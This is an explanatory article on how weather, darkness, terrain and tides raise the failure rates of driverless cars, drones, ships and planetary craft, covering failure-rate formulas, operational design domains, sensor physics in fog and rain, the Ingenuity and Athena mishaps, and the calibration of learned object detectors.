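# Deploying autonomous systems when weather, terrain and tides change their failure rates

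## Operating conditions, failure rates and limits

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a driverless car, a drone, an underwater vehicle or a spacecraft, that operates with little or no human control. These machines fail more often in some conditions than in others, and their operators can usually choose when and where to run them. The safety of a system therefore depends on that choice as well as on components such as its brakes and software.

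A driverless car's trip across a city is more likely to go wrong in a cloudburst than on a dry morning, even if the vehicle, its software and the streets are the same. In the rain, drops sit on the camera lenses, standing water covers the lane markings, and the car needs more road to stop. Working out how much more likely a failure is, and when the operator should keep the car in the depot, requires a few definitions.

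### Failure rates and exposure

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations' shipping agency, adopted a first global code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) defines a failure as the loss of an item's ability to perform its specified function. Under this definition, an undamaged camera has failed if it returns a picture of grey water. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a standard vocabulary for automated driving, uses a narrower term, "system failure", for malfunctions, and excludes a driver-assistance feature's temporary lapses when they result from inherent design limits. Much of what bad weather does to a vehicle is therefore a failure under the IMO's definition but not a system failure under SAE's. A failure count means little unless the reader knows whether it covers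 crashes, stoppages, lost vehicles or wrong readings.

The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of use, such as per million miles or per flight hour. Exposure is the amount of use in a given condition. Dividing the number of failures in that condition by the exposure gives a condition-specific failure rate. For example, four failures in 200,000 miles driven in heavy rain give a rate of 20 per million miles.

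Reliability engineers also use an instantaneous failure rate, usually written λ(t). Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it as the probability that an item which has survived until time t fails in the next short interval, divided by the length of that interval, as the interval shrinks towards zero. Textbooks mostly show this rate changing with age. In the "bathtub curve" that IEEE's *Failure Rate* describes, it starts high while defective units drop out, stays roughly flat through middle life and climbs again as parts wear out. Weather can change the rate temporarily. A cloudburst can raise a three-year-old car's failure rate within minutes, and the rate comes down again when the sky clears, so waiting can reduce the risk from rain, although it does not reverse wear.

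Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that an item works without failure "under stated conditions for a stated period of time" (Reliabilityweb, *Introduction to Reliability Engineering*). The conditions are easy to leave out. The sample safety requirement in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari et al., 2024) includes them, allowing fewer than one accident per million hours of driving in daylight on major highways. Without the daylight and highway conditions, the number would describe an unknown mix of easy and hard driving.

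### The average over conditions

The overall failure rate is a weighted average. For each condition, multiply the share of exposure in that condition by the failure rate in that condition, then add up the results:

λ̄ = Σ p(c) × λ(c)

Here c is a condition, p(c) is the share of all miles driven in that condition, λ(c) is the failure rate in that condition, and Σ is the sum over all conditions. The conditions must not overlap, and the shares must add up to one.

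Suppose a fleet has 1 failure per million miles in dry weather and 20 per million in heavy rain, and drives 5% of its miles in heavy rain.

| Condition | Share of miles | Failures per million miles in that condition | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 95% | 1 | 0.95 |
| Heavy rain | 5% | 20 | 1.00 |
| All miles | 100% | | 1.95 |

Rainy miles make up 5% of the total but account for 51% of the failures, so an operator who cancels them eliminates that share. Postponing them to dry hours eliminates 49%, because failures still occur on those miles at the dry rate.

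If this fleet moved to a city where it drove 15% of its miles in heavy rain, its average failure rate would rise to 3.85, nearly double, with no change to the vehicles. A good record in a dry place is therefore weak evidence about a wet one unless someone has measured the two rates separately. The benefit of avoiding heavy rain also depends on how much the rates differ. If the rate in heavy rain were 2 instead of 20, the average in the original city would be 1.05, and giving up the rainy miles would remove less than a tenth of the failures.

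### The chance that one mission fails

A fleet manager can plan with averages. Someone about to launch a single vehicle wants to know the chance that this particular mission fails, and the conditions may change on the way. The formula is:

P(failure) = 1 − exp(−∫ λ(c(t)) dt)

The formula takes the failure rate for the condition c(t) at each moment t, adds up that rate over the whole mission (the integral, ∫), and converts the total into a probability. The conversion uses a standard result, given in IEEE's *Hazard Function*, that the probability of surviving to a given time is the exponential of minus the accumulated rate. The exponential arises because the mission can be divided into many short steps. The chance of getting through each step is one minus a small number, and the chance of getting through all of them is the product of those terms, which approaches an exponential as the steps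 get shorter.

For the invented car, one can add up the failure rate over miles instead of hours. A 20-mile trip in the dry accumulates 20 millionths, so the chance of failure is about 1 in 50,000. If ten of the miles are in heavy rain, the total is 10 plus 200 millionths, or about 1 in 4,800. The exponential makes no visible difference at such low values, but it does on long, risky missions. Another invented example is an underwater vehicle with a failure rate of 0.001 per hour in open water and 0.02 per hour under ice. On a mission of 80 hours in open water and 20 under ice, the accumulated rate is 0.08 + 0.40 = 0.48, with five sixths of it coming from the fifth of the mission spent under ice. The chance of losing the vehicle is therefore 1 − exp(−0.48), or about 38%.

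The formula is valid only when the failure rate depends on the present condition alone. If ice builds up on a propeller or cold drains a battery, an hour in bad weather raises the rate for the hours after it, so c(t) must also include the mission's history.

### Failures that come together

An operator cannot tell from either formula whether units will fail one at a time or together. In a common-cause failure, several units fail together because the same condition affects them all. Such failures matter most where engineers have fitted a second sensor as a backup for the first.

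Suppose each of two sensors misses an obstacle once in 1,000 times in the dry and once in 20 times in heavy rain, and that their misses are independent within each condition. (These numbers are invented too.) If 5% of the driving is in heavy rain, each sensor misses 3.45 times in 1,000 on average. An engineer who squares that average would expect both sensors to miss together about 12 times in a million. The true figure is about 126 times in a million. The estimate is about ten times too low, even though the average for each sensor is correct, because nearly all the joint misses happen in the rain, when both sensors miss far more often.

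Under the IMO's code, safety measures should cover both single failures and foreseeable events that affect more than one system at the same time, mainly through independent layers of protection. Fleets face the same problem, since one storm covers a whole city and many cars can encounter flooded streets in the same hour. Flooded streets have caused trouble for the robotaxi company Waymo.

### Limits one can calculate, and limits one cannot

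Some limits are physical, meaning that they follow from measurable properties of the equipment. A typical example is the highest wind in which an aircraft can hold its position. A drone with a top airspeed of 15 metres per second cannot hover over a fixed point in a steady wind of 18 metres per second. It will drift downwind at 3 metres per second or faster, however good its software is. An operator can compare these limits with a forecast. IMO lists maximum wind speed and wave height among the things a ship system's design documents should state.

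A learned component is software whose makers fitted its behaviour to data instead of writing explicit rules. The part of a driverless car that picks out pedestrians in camera images is usually a learned component. It has no counterpart to the 15 metres per second limit. It misses pedestrians more often in rain, but only testing can show how much more often, and its miss rate may also rise in some condition that nobody thought to test. An input unlike its training data is called out-of-distribution. Leahy and colleagues make a related point about autonomous systems in general, that the real world has many "unknown unknowns" that designers did not anticipate and so could not model. In the formulas, λ(c) is uncertain for a learned component, and the list of conditions c may be incomplete.

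The go/no-go decision is the choice, made before a mission, of whether to start it. Driving standards put this decision outside the driving software's job. SAE International's definition of the driving task includes steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres, but excludes "whether, when, and where to travel". A "dispatching entity", in practice the fleet's operator, checks that each vehicle is ready and then switches on its driving system. Remote assistants, who advise stuck cars, do not decide in that role when trips begin. Software may also handle dispatch, but as a separate function from driving. A car that drives well in light rain can still be caught in a cloudburst if it is dispatched just before one.

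### Operational design domain and operational envelope

Designers write down the conditions they designed a system for. For road vehicles, SAE International calls the conditions in which a driving system is "specifically designed to function" its operational design domain (ODD). These can include places, road types, traffic, weather, time of day and speed. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour. Another is a truck that carries parts by day along one fixed route from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away.

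The ODD describes the conditions a vehicle is meant to operate in, so it does not change when the weather does. ASAM's *OpenODD*, a proposal from an automotive standards association for writing ODDs in machine-readable form, uses a separate term, "operational domain", for the actual conditions. A vehicle has left its ODD when the two no longer match. SAE International notes that weather and lane markings can change quickly during a trip and that a brief change need not count as leaving the ODD. In its example, a highway system that needs visible lane lines continues across a short stretch of faded paint, using its map and the vehicle ahead. If the lines disappear for longer, the system alerts the human to take over. A vehicle that must manage without a human has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop, by itself.

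Ship designers use a related term, the operational envelope. ISO's *Ships and marine technology* (2022) defines it as the conditions and related modes of operator control under which an autonomous ship system should operate, "including all tolerable events". A tolerable event is one for which the designers have prepared a response that keeps the ship inside the envelope. Heavy weather, damage, poor communications and operator errors can all qualify. ISO took the idea from SAE's operational design domain (ODD) and changed the name for two reasons. First, the envelope covers operation under human control, so it also has to set out which tasks belong to people and which to automation. Second, when a car that relies on a human backup leaves its ODD, the human's takeover is the fallback, whereas a planned handover to a ship's remote operator can be ordinary operation within the envelope. A ship's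 fallback state is for when it cannot stay within the envelope.

IMO's code uses both terms. Each automated system on board has its own ODD, and the ship has one envelope that covers all of them. Suppose fog puts a camera-based lookout system outside its ODD, but the radar and a remote operator can still do the lookout's work. The ship is then in a "degraded state" but still within its envelope. A ship that leaves its envelope should enter a fallback state, and if it doesn't, it is in an "unsafe state". The vocabulary is not yet settled. IMO counts internal events such as component failures as part of an ODD, while SAE's definition mainly covers the surroundings. *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, from the ship certifier Lloyd's Register, proposes a refined envelope to clear up remaining ambiguities.

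### What a boundary promises

An ODD boundary marks the conditions that the designers say they built the system for. The system can fail within those conditions and may still work outside them.

The failure rate inside the boundary should be low, but it is not zero. The invented fleet still fails once per million miles in dry conditions. Real systems also fail in conditions their makers planned for. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, describe how more than half a dozen robotaxis stopped in a San Francisco street in June 2022 and blocked traffic for a couple of hours, until employees moved them by hand. That September, another robotaxi stopped on streetcar tracks and delayed 140 passengers for seven minutes. The workshop's participants treated both as cases of systems failing to behave as expected within their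 ODD. ASAM wants every listed attribute to fall clearly inside or outside the boundary, but acknowledges in the same document that no list of attributes can be exhaustive.

The failure rate also rises gradually as rain gets heavier and doesn't jump at the boundary. Designers set a limit such as 10 millimetres an hour because the operator and the computer both need a threshold they can check, but the car is hardly safer at 9.9 millimetres than at 10.1. A cautious operator may well stop before the ODD requires it. An operator who stops later may see no failures and wrongly conclude that the car can handle heavy rain. At 20 failures per million miles, twenty times the dry rate, a hundred ten-mile trips through cloudbursts have a 98% chance of passing without a failure.

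## How weather, light, terrain and tides cause failures

Different conditions affect different parts of a machine. Rain affects a car mainly through its sensors and tyres, cold cuts the energy a drone's battery can deliver, and bare sand gives a navigation camera nothing to track. Basic physics is enough to calculate some of these effects, but others show up only in measurements.

### Lidar in fog

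Lidar measures distance by firing pulses of infrared light and timing their reflections. Fog droplets scatter light out of the pulse on its way to an object and back. Each metre of uniform fog removes the same fraction of the remaining light, so the share that survives a distance d is exp(−αd), where α is the fog's attenuation coefficient. A pulse travels 2R to reach an object at range R and return, so the object's reflection is its clear-air reflection multiplied by exp(−2αR). *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021) derives this result.

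Weather stations report visibility, V, from which α can be calculated. Visibility is the distance at which an object's contrast drops to 5% of its clear-air value, so setting exp(−αV) equal to 0.05 gives α = ln(20)/V, or about 3/V. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) used this relation to set the fog levels in *FogDrive*, a simulated driving dataset. At 100 metres visibility, α is about 0.03 per metre. For an object 50 metres away, 2αR is 2 × 0.03 × 50 = 3, and exp(−3) is about 5%. This matches the 5% in the definition of visibility because the pulse travels 100 metres through the fog, out and back.

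The same formula gives the share of the clear-air signal that comes back at other distances:

| Visibility | Object at 25 m | Object at 50 m | Object at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 200 m | 47% | 22% | 5% |
| 100 m | 22% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 50 m | 5% | 0.25% | 0.0006% |

Doubling the range squares the surviving fraction, so lidar that works well at 25 metres can be useless at 100. A lidar's ability to register a 5% return depends on its power and on the object, since a white van reflects far more than a dark coat. In Panwar and colleagues' simulation of fog with 50 metres visibility, lidar returned almost nothing from beyond about 36 metres. *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles*, a review, gives a cut-off of 20 metres for the same visibility. By the formula, 1.3% of the signal survives at 36 metres and 9% at 20 metres, so the two figures probably reflect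 different sensors and targets.

Fog also scatters some light back to the sensor. Many lidars record only the strongest reflection of each pulse, so when the fog's reflection is stronger than the object's, the lidar records a point in mid-air close to the car and misses the object behind it. Hahner and colleagues found that this noise is uneven. One real scene had few false points on the side of the road where a hill stood close by, and many on the other side, where there was open space behind a guardrail. Software that treats the false points as obstacles makes the car brake unnecessarily, while software that discards them as noise may treat the road as empty when a stopped vehicle is in the fog.

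The calculation assumes that fog is equally thick everywhere, but often it isn't. *Fog-FWL* (2026) used a fog machine to put a local bank of fog between a lidar and its target vehicles. The fog weakened some rays much more than others, and parts of a vehicle disappeared while the rest stayed visible. Parts of objects tended to disappear when the average return fell below 40% of its clear-air strength. A single visibility figure for a whole road can therefore be too high for one stretch of it.

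### Cameras and radar

Light travels only one way, from the object to the camera, so the object keeps exp(−αR) of its contrast. At 50 metres in 100-metre visibility that is 22%, compared with 5% for the lidar signal. The remaining 78% of the light in that part of the picture comes from the fog, which is why distant objects fade into grey. Researchers disagree about which sensor is affected more. Panwar and colleagues rank the camera worst, while the 2025 review *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* ranks lidar worst. Lidar's two-way trip supports the review as far as the raw signal goes. How well the software copes with a faded picture is a separate matter that depends on its training data.

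Automotive radar usually sends out radio waves at 77 gigahertz, with a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. Fog droplets measure roughly 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre, so much smaller than the wavelength that the waves pass through fog almost undisturbed. Panwar and colleagues therefore left radar unchanged in their simulated fog. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026), a study of vehicles that share sensor data, did the same for fog and rain, on the grounds that radar is minimally affected and that nobody had validated a model of its degradation.

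That choice is harder to defend for rain, because raindrops are millimetres across, close to the radar's wavelength. The best outdoor evidence comes from *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, 2026). Britain's National Physical Laboratory and Met Office pointed radars, lidars and cameras at fixed targets up to 250 metres away and ran them from January 2022 to March 2024. In the heaviest rain, at more than 100 millimetres an hour and with some hail, the signal from a radar target 175 metres away dropped by 20 decibels, to one hundredth of its normal strength, which almost hid the target. Over that whole day, the signal fell by about 0.16 decibels for each extra millimetre of rain per hour. At that rate, rain of 10 millimetres an hour weakens the signal by about 30%, a modest loss for a sensor that routinely handles strong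 and weak echoes.

Lidar loses range at lower rainfall rates than this. *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* cites controlled experiments in which rain of 45 millimetres an hour shortened lidar's recognition distance by about 30%. Another review, *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*, reports that even rain of 2 millimetres an hour reduces lidar visibility from 2 kilometres to 1.2.

Smith and colleagues also found that the weather between sensor and target was only part of the problem. During a second, lighter spell of rain, below 7 millimetres an hour, the camera's picture was at times less sharp than it had been in the downpour, because drops had settled on the window of its housing. All three kinds of sensor took time to recover after the heavy rain. On a foggy morning the radar signal kept weakening for hours while visibility stayed constant, which the team attributed to moisture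 building up on the targets and the sensor. An operator can't tell directly from a forecast how wet a sensor's window will be. Even with five instruments measuring drops across a small site, the one-minute rain rate was uncertain by up to about 20 millimetres an hour. The team doubts that a single weather figure can mark the point at which a sensor becomes untrustworthy, which is a problem for anyone writing a limit of 10 millimetres an hour into an ODD. However, their published results cover only a few selected days, and they have yet to analyse many of the other fogs they recorded.

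Indoor tests offer more control. Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, drove a car towards a row of sensors through artificial rain and fog. The lidar recorded about 14,000 points on the ground in dry air, 8,000 in rain and 2,000 in very dense fog with 8 metres of visibility. It lost points in rain partly because puddles deflected its beams. The radar detected the car in every condition, but it also registered raindrops, out to about 5 metres in light rain and 11 metres in heavy rain. Indoor results do not apply exactly to a street. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) notes that indoor rain can be uneven, with peaks directly under the nozzles, so a nominal 98 millimetres an hour in a test hall may differ from the same rate outdoors.

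### Darkness and glare

Lidar and radar emit their own light or radio waves, whereas a camera depends on the sun, street lamps or headlights. Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri simulated the effect of darkness in *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*. Their camera detected a vehicle at up to 204.8 metres by day and 135.0 metres at night. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires a forward detection range of at least 150 metres at 130 kilometres an hour, so a car with only this camera could not lawfully drive at that speed after dark. Adding a lidar increased the night range to 193.4 metres. The simulated weather was clear, and fog would remove much of the range gained from the lidar.

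Too much light also causes problems. A low sun near the target can overwhelm a camera or a lidar. In Smith and colleagues' test, a camera began overexposing the white parts of its target as the morning fog thinned and the light changed. Overexposure leaves a blank patch in the car's image where a lane marking or a pale vehicle should be.

### Braking, wind and cold

A car that detects an obstacle in time still has to stop. Its brakes must remove its kinetic energy, ½mv², and the most force the tyres can apply is μmg, where m is the car's mass, v its speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and μ the friction coefficient between tyre and road. Setting the energy equal to force times distance gives the stopping distance:

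d = v² / (2μg)

A car's braking distance doesn't depend on its mass. At 40 miles per hour (17.9 metres per second), a car stops in about 23 metres on dry asphalt with a friction coefficient μ of 0.7, but needs about 82 metres on packed snow with μ = 0.2. These are typical textbook values of μ, and real roads vary. The distances also exclude the time the computer and brakes take to respond, and half a second at this speed adds another 9 metres. Software that assumes dry-road braking on snow will brake too late to stop in time.

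For a drone, the main physical quantities are wind and stored energy. Wind makes a round trip longer, even with a tailwind one way, because the drone loses more time flying against the wind than it saves flying with it. If the drone's airspeed is v and the wind blows along the route at speed w, the trip takes 1/(1 − w²/v²) times as long as in still air. With an airspeed of 15 metres per second and a wind of 10 metres per second, it takes 1.8 times as long. *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (Zhang, Furqan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on drone reliability, names energy as a primary threat because flat batteries often force drones to abandon long missions.

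Cold reduces the energy a drone can draw from its battery during a flight. The chemical reactions in a lithium battery slow down and its internal resistance rises, so the voltage sags when the motors draw a heavy current. The flight controller may then start a landing with charge still in the battery. In freezing drizzle or cloud, water freezes onto the rotor blades and roughens them, which cuts lift and increases drag. The motors then need more power to hold the same height, and if ice breaks off one blade before another, the rotor vibrates.

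In *Weather constraints on global drone flyability* (2021), Gao, Hugenholtz and colleagues compared drones' limits for wind, temperature and precipitation with weather records from around the world to estimate how long drones could fly each day. For common drones, the global median was 5.7 hours a day, or 2.0 if operators flew only in daylight. For weather-resistant models, it was 20.4 hours, or 12.3 in daylight. An operator can therefore gain far more flying time from a tougher aircraft than from a better forecast. These figures describe a typical place, but flying conditions are much worse over oceans and at high latitudes than in warm, dry continental interiors.

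### Terrain and light on Mars and the Moon

Engineers could calculate how seasonal changes in the air on Mars would affect NASA's Ingenuity helicopter, but the ground beneath it proved harder to allow for. They built Ingenuity for up to five test flights over 30 days, and it made 72 flights in almost three years. The air on Mars is about one hundredth as dense as the air on Earth, and it thins further in some seasons. Håvard Grip, then the chief pilot, explained in *Flying on Mars Is Getting Harder and Harder* (2021) that the team had designed for air of at least 0.0145 kilograms per cubic metre but now expected 0.012. A rotor's lift is proportional to air density and to the square of its speed, so the thinner air would take away 17% of the lift. The team raised the rotor speed from 2,537 to 2,700 revolutions per minute, which increased lift by about 13%, and Ingenuity kept flying.

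Terrain ended Ingenuity's mission on 18 January 2024. The helicopter estimated its motion with a downward-facing camera, by following visible features on the ground from one picture to the next. Universe Magazine's *Mars aircraft accident investigation* explains that this method was intended for flat, pebbly terrain with plenty of texture. On its last flight, Ingenuity was over steep sand ripples with hardly any features. Grip, quoted by SpaceNews, gave the root cause as "degraded navigation due to visually bland terrain, possibly in combination with high local slopes". JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) describes the most likely sequence, in which the navigation system ran short of features to track about 20 seconds after take-off, and the helicopter came down with too much sideways speed, hit the slope of a ripple and pitched over, breaking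 its rotor blades with the sudden movement. The investigators had no black box or witnesses, so they reconstructed this sequence from the last data and from photographs. The camera and rotors had no known fault before the flight.

Light also affected the landing of Athena, which the Houston company Intuitive Machines built for its IM-2 mission. The lander touched down near the Moon's south pole on 6 March 2025 and ended up on its side in a shallow crater, 250 metres from its target according to Gizmodo's *Intuitive Machines Reveals Why Its Moon Lander Faceplanted Into a Crater*. Spaceflight Now's *Intuitive Machines’ CEO points to issues that prevented upright touchdown* (2025) reported three causes that Steve Altemus, the chief executive, gave on an earnings call. Noise in the laser altimeter prevented accurate height readings during the descent. Low sunlight and rugged ground produced long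 shadows and dim light, which made precise navigation harder. The third cause was the tuning of the software that recognised craters.

A low sun casts long shadows. The length of a shadow is the object's height divided by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon, so with the sun at 5 degrees, a boulder one metre high casts a shadow 11 metres long. The shaded part of a crater can also change shape as the sun moves round, and a lander that finds its position by matching craters to stored pictures then has to match them under different light. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *IM-2’s Imperfect Landing Due to Altimeter Interference, South Pole Lighting Conditions* (2025), a NASA orbiter had taken Athena's stored pictures from a height of 100 kilometres, too far away to show accurately how the craters would appear to the lander. Scientific American's *Athena Lunar Lander Declared Dead on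 the Moon* reported that, with the lander's solar panels facing the wrong way for the sun and the crater extremely cold, the company did not expect Athena to recharge and declared the mission over.

This is a company's account of its own failure, although Altemus said independent reviewers had taken part. It does not establish how much the shadows contributed, since the faulty altimeter might have caused the failure by itself. Aerospace America lists changes to the next lander that address both problems: a larger library of crater maps, twelve orbits before landing instead of three, and a second set of laser rangefinders from a separate vendor. Using a second vendor protects against a flaw in one design, but the engineers were still working out where the noise had come from.

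Neither Ingenuity's navigation system nor Athena's is known to have been a learned component. Software that follows explicit rules can also depend on features of its surroundings, such as textured ground or familiar shadows, and fail without them.

### Tides

A tide changes the depth of the water, the speed and direction of the current, and the position of the shoreline. On most coasts the water takes about six hours to rise from low to high and another six to fall. The level changes fastest in the middle of each rise or fall, with half of the change in the third and fourth hours according to the sailors' "rule of twelfths". Where the tidal range is 6 metres, the level can therefore fall by 3 metres in two hours.

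The depth of water under a ship's keel is the charted depth plus the height of the tide, minus the draught (how deep the hull sits). An autonomous vessel with a draught of 5 metres, in a channel with a charted depth of 4 metres and 3 metres of tide, has 2 metres of water under its keel. If the tide is falling at 1.5 metres an hour, the vessel will touch the bottom in 80 minutes. Stopping in place is usually a reasonable fallback for a car, but it would run this vessel aground.

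Currents affect slow vehicles most. A strong current carries an underwater vehicle backwards, as a strong wind does a drone. A weaker current can cause navigation errors that go unnoticed. Satellite navigation does not work under water, and a vehicle that estimates its position from its speed through the water will be wrong by the distance the water has moved. An unmeasured current of half a metre per second puts the estimate out by 1.8 kilometres after an hour. Sonar that measures speed over the seabed removes most of this error, but only while the seabed is within range.

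The shoreline also moves with the tide. A landing spot that was firm sand in a drone's morning survey may be under water by the afternoon, and the sea may cover a ground robot's route home. Tide tables predict the tides caused by the moon and sun years ahead, but they leave out storm surge, the extra water height that strong onshore wind and low air pressure can add.

In low-lying coastal cities, high tides can also make rain flood the roads, because many storm drains empty into the sea by gravity. The flow varies roughly with the square root of the height difference between the water in the street and the water at the outlet. In an invented example, the street is 1.2 metres above the outlet, and a very high tide rises to 0.3 metres below the street. This cuts the height difference to a quarter, so the drain carries half as much. Rain that needs 70% of the drain's normal capacity drains away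 at low tide, and the high tide alone doesn't reach the street. When they coincide, the drain can carry only 50% of its normal capacity, and the other 20% collects in the street for as long as the tide stays high.

Standing water covers the lane markings a driverless car looks for. It also deflects lidar beams, as the puddles did in Sezgin and colleagues' test hall. A flat sheet of water gives little sign of its depth, so the car may drive in at normal speed and lose grip or stall.

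### Combined conditions

Many of these effects multiply when they occur together. If fog lets through 50% of a lidar's signal and rain lets through 40%, the two together let through 20%, because the light has to pass through both.

The combination of poor sensing and poor grip is more dangerous, because each uses up the margin that would have compensated for the other. Guo (2025), in *Speed control methods for autonomous vehicles*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, treats a car as safe when it can stop within the distance at which it detects an obstacle. Applying that test to a car at 40 miles per hour with a half-second delay, and supposing that it detects obstacles at 100 metres in clear air and 40 metres in fog, gives:

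| Conditions | Detection distance | Stopping distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, clear air | 100 m | 32 m | 68 m |
| Dry road, fog | 40 m | 32 m | 8 m |
| Packed snow, clear air | 100 m | 91 m | 9 m |
| Packed snow, fog | 40 m | 91 m | −51 m |

The car avoids the obstacle in fog alone or on snow alone, but hits it at about 31 miles per hour when the two are combined. Snow makes the braking distance 3.5 times as long and fog divides the detection distance by 2.5, so together they make the ratio of braking distance to detection distance nearly nine times as large. A 6% downhill slope also lengthens the braking distance, by about 2 metres on the dry road and about 35 metres on snow.

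An operator who tests each condition separately can easily miss their combined effect. Even tests that combine conditions may not show how much each one contributes. For *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025), researchers photographed a car and a dummy pedestrian on a Virginia test road in clear daylight, in rain by day, and in rain at night with and without street lamps. They took no pictures on a clear night, so their results cannot show how much of the loss in perception at night came from the rain.

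The same multiplication can bring down a drone. Suppose a drone can fly for 30 minutes on a warm battery, at an airspeed of 15 metres per second, and has a job 6 kilometres away. The round trip takes about 13 minutes in still air, and 24 minutes if the drone flies out against a 10-metre-per-second wind and returns with it. If cold cuts the battery's energy by a quarter, the drone can fly for only 22.5 minutes. It can complete the trip in the wind or in the cold, but with both it runs out of power on the way back, more than 2 kilometres from home.

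## How learned systems differ from systems with fixed physical limits

An operator can work out before take-off whether a drone will run out of power in a cold headwind, but nobody can work out in advance the error rate of the software that detects pedestrians in a driverless car's camera images. That rate depends on how the scene compares with the software's training data, and forecasts don't include that comparison.

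### Limits with a known edge

A crosswind limit is a typical physical limit. To fly a straight route across the wind, a drone has to point partly into it, so that some of its airspeed cancels the wind's sideways push. If v is the airspeed and w the crosswind, the speed left over for the route is:

forward speed = √(v² − w²)

A drone with an airspeed of 15 metres per second advances along its route at 12 metres per second in a crosswind of 9, and at 9 in a crosswind of 12. In a crosswind of 15 it makes no progress. Engineers can confirm this limit by flying the drone in stronger and stronger wind, and the operator can then set a lower one, such as 10 metres per second, which leaves a margin of 5 for gusts. Engineers don't need to test calmer days separately, because a drone that holds its route in a wind of 10 will also hold it in a wind of 8.

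A learned component has no equation that gives its limits. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the software until its outputs match the labels on a set of example pictures. This makes the software reliable on pictures much like the examples. On other pictures, the software extrapolates, and even the engineers who trained it can't tell how by inspecting the numbers. Passing a test in heavy rain therefore doesn't guarantee that it will pass one in drizzle.

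Most autonomous machines have both fixed physical limits and limits that come from their training. A driverless car's stopping distance on snow depends on friction and speed, while its chance of recognising a snow-covered cyclist depends on its training.

### A boundary with many dimensions

The standard way to look for a learned component's limits is to degrade its input and count the extra errors. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich established the method in 2019 with ImageNet-C, a collection of ordinary photographs with artificial fog, snow, blur and other faults added at five levels of severity. More recent experiments use real weather and driving scenes.

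In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on 12,424 pictures from clear days only. They tested the detectors, without any adjustment, on 490 pictures taken in fog, 1,661 in rain, 496 in snow and 487 at night. They scored each detector by its mean average precision, which rises when the detector finds more of the cars, buses, trucks and people in a picture and falls when it reports objects that aren't there. The largest drop, 62.9%, came at night. A drop of that size would lower a daytime score of 0.60 to about 0.22. Averaged over the four conditions, the weakest design, DETR, kept 69% of its clear-day score.

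The team attributes these losses to the weather and darkness alone, which is probably too strong. The training pictures came from a collection recorded on American roads and the test pictures from one recorded in Switzerland, so some of the loss may come from differences in streets, vehicles and cameras. Testing the detectors on clear-day pictures of the Swiss roads would have separated the two effects.

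The change in conditions also caused the largest losses for buses and the smallest for cars. The detectors may have had too few buses to learn from, since the training pictures contained 139,549 cars and only 2,732 buses. However, the fog pictures contained just 23 buses, too few for a precise result. A detector does not have one fog limit, because it may find cars in fog where it misses buses, or find buses from behind and miss them from the side.

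A change in the traffic situation can matter as much as a change in the weather. In *Safe2Drive*, Sahu, Panda and colleagues (2026) tested two "end-to-end" driving models, which use learned software for the whole task from sensor data to driving commands. LEAD uses cameras, lidar and radar, and SimLingo uses only cameras. On an established set of simulated routes, LEAD had scored 94.7 out of 100 and SimLingo 85.1. On 100 new routes with roadworks, pedestrians who ran into the road, and people hidden behind vehicles or buildings, LEAD scored 40.0 and SimLingo 41.0, even though the routes were in simulated towns where both models had trained. Some of the new routes also had fog or storms, so the new situations may not explain the whole drop.

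One of the stormy-night runs shows roughly which limits were physical and which were learned. A child ran across the road and came into SimLingo's view 0.65 seconds before the car hit the child at 35.9 kilometres an hour. At that speed the car covers about 6.5 metres in 0.65 seconds but needs about 10 metres to stop on wet asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.5, so no software could have avoided the collision by braking at first sight. Full braking could still have cut the impact speed to about 22 kilometres an hour, but SimLingo did not brake steadily. LEAD had 1.2 seconds, alternated between braking and accelerating, and hit the child at 20.7 kilometres an hour.

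Testing every combination of conditions is impractical. Suppose an engineer describes a scene by ten attributes, such as rain, light, road surface and traffic, and divides each into five levels. That gives 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, combinations. Testing one combination a minute would take more than 18 years.

### Errors made with high confidence

Learned detectors usually attach a confidence score to each output, but nothing in the usual calculation ensures that the score falls when weather makes the output unreliable.

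Many classifiers calculate confidence with the softmax function, which converts the raw scores for all possible labels into percentages that add up to 100. If "road" has a raw score of 6 and "pedestrian" a score of 1, the confidence in "road" is e⁶/(e⁶ + e¹), or 99.3%. This number compares the labels with one another and does not measure how closely the picture resembles the training data, so a blurred shape behind a wet lens can receive the same 99% as a clear view of tarmac.

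Mahin and colleagues measured this problem with the expected calibration error. They sorted detections into bins by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of detections that were correct:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of detections in bin m and N is the total number. Suppose a detector reports 1,000 objects, each with 90% confidence. If 900 are correct, the error is zero. If fog reduces the number of correct detections to 600 while the confidence stays at 90%, the error is 0.30. Mahin and colleagues found the smallest mismatch between confidence and accuracy in the YOLO family, a widely used group of fast detectors, so the choice of detector affects how far an operator can trust the reported confidence.

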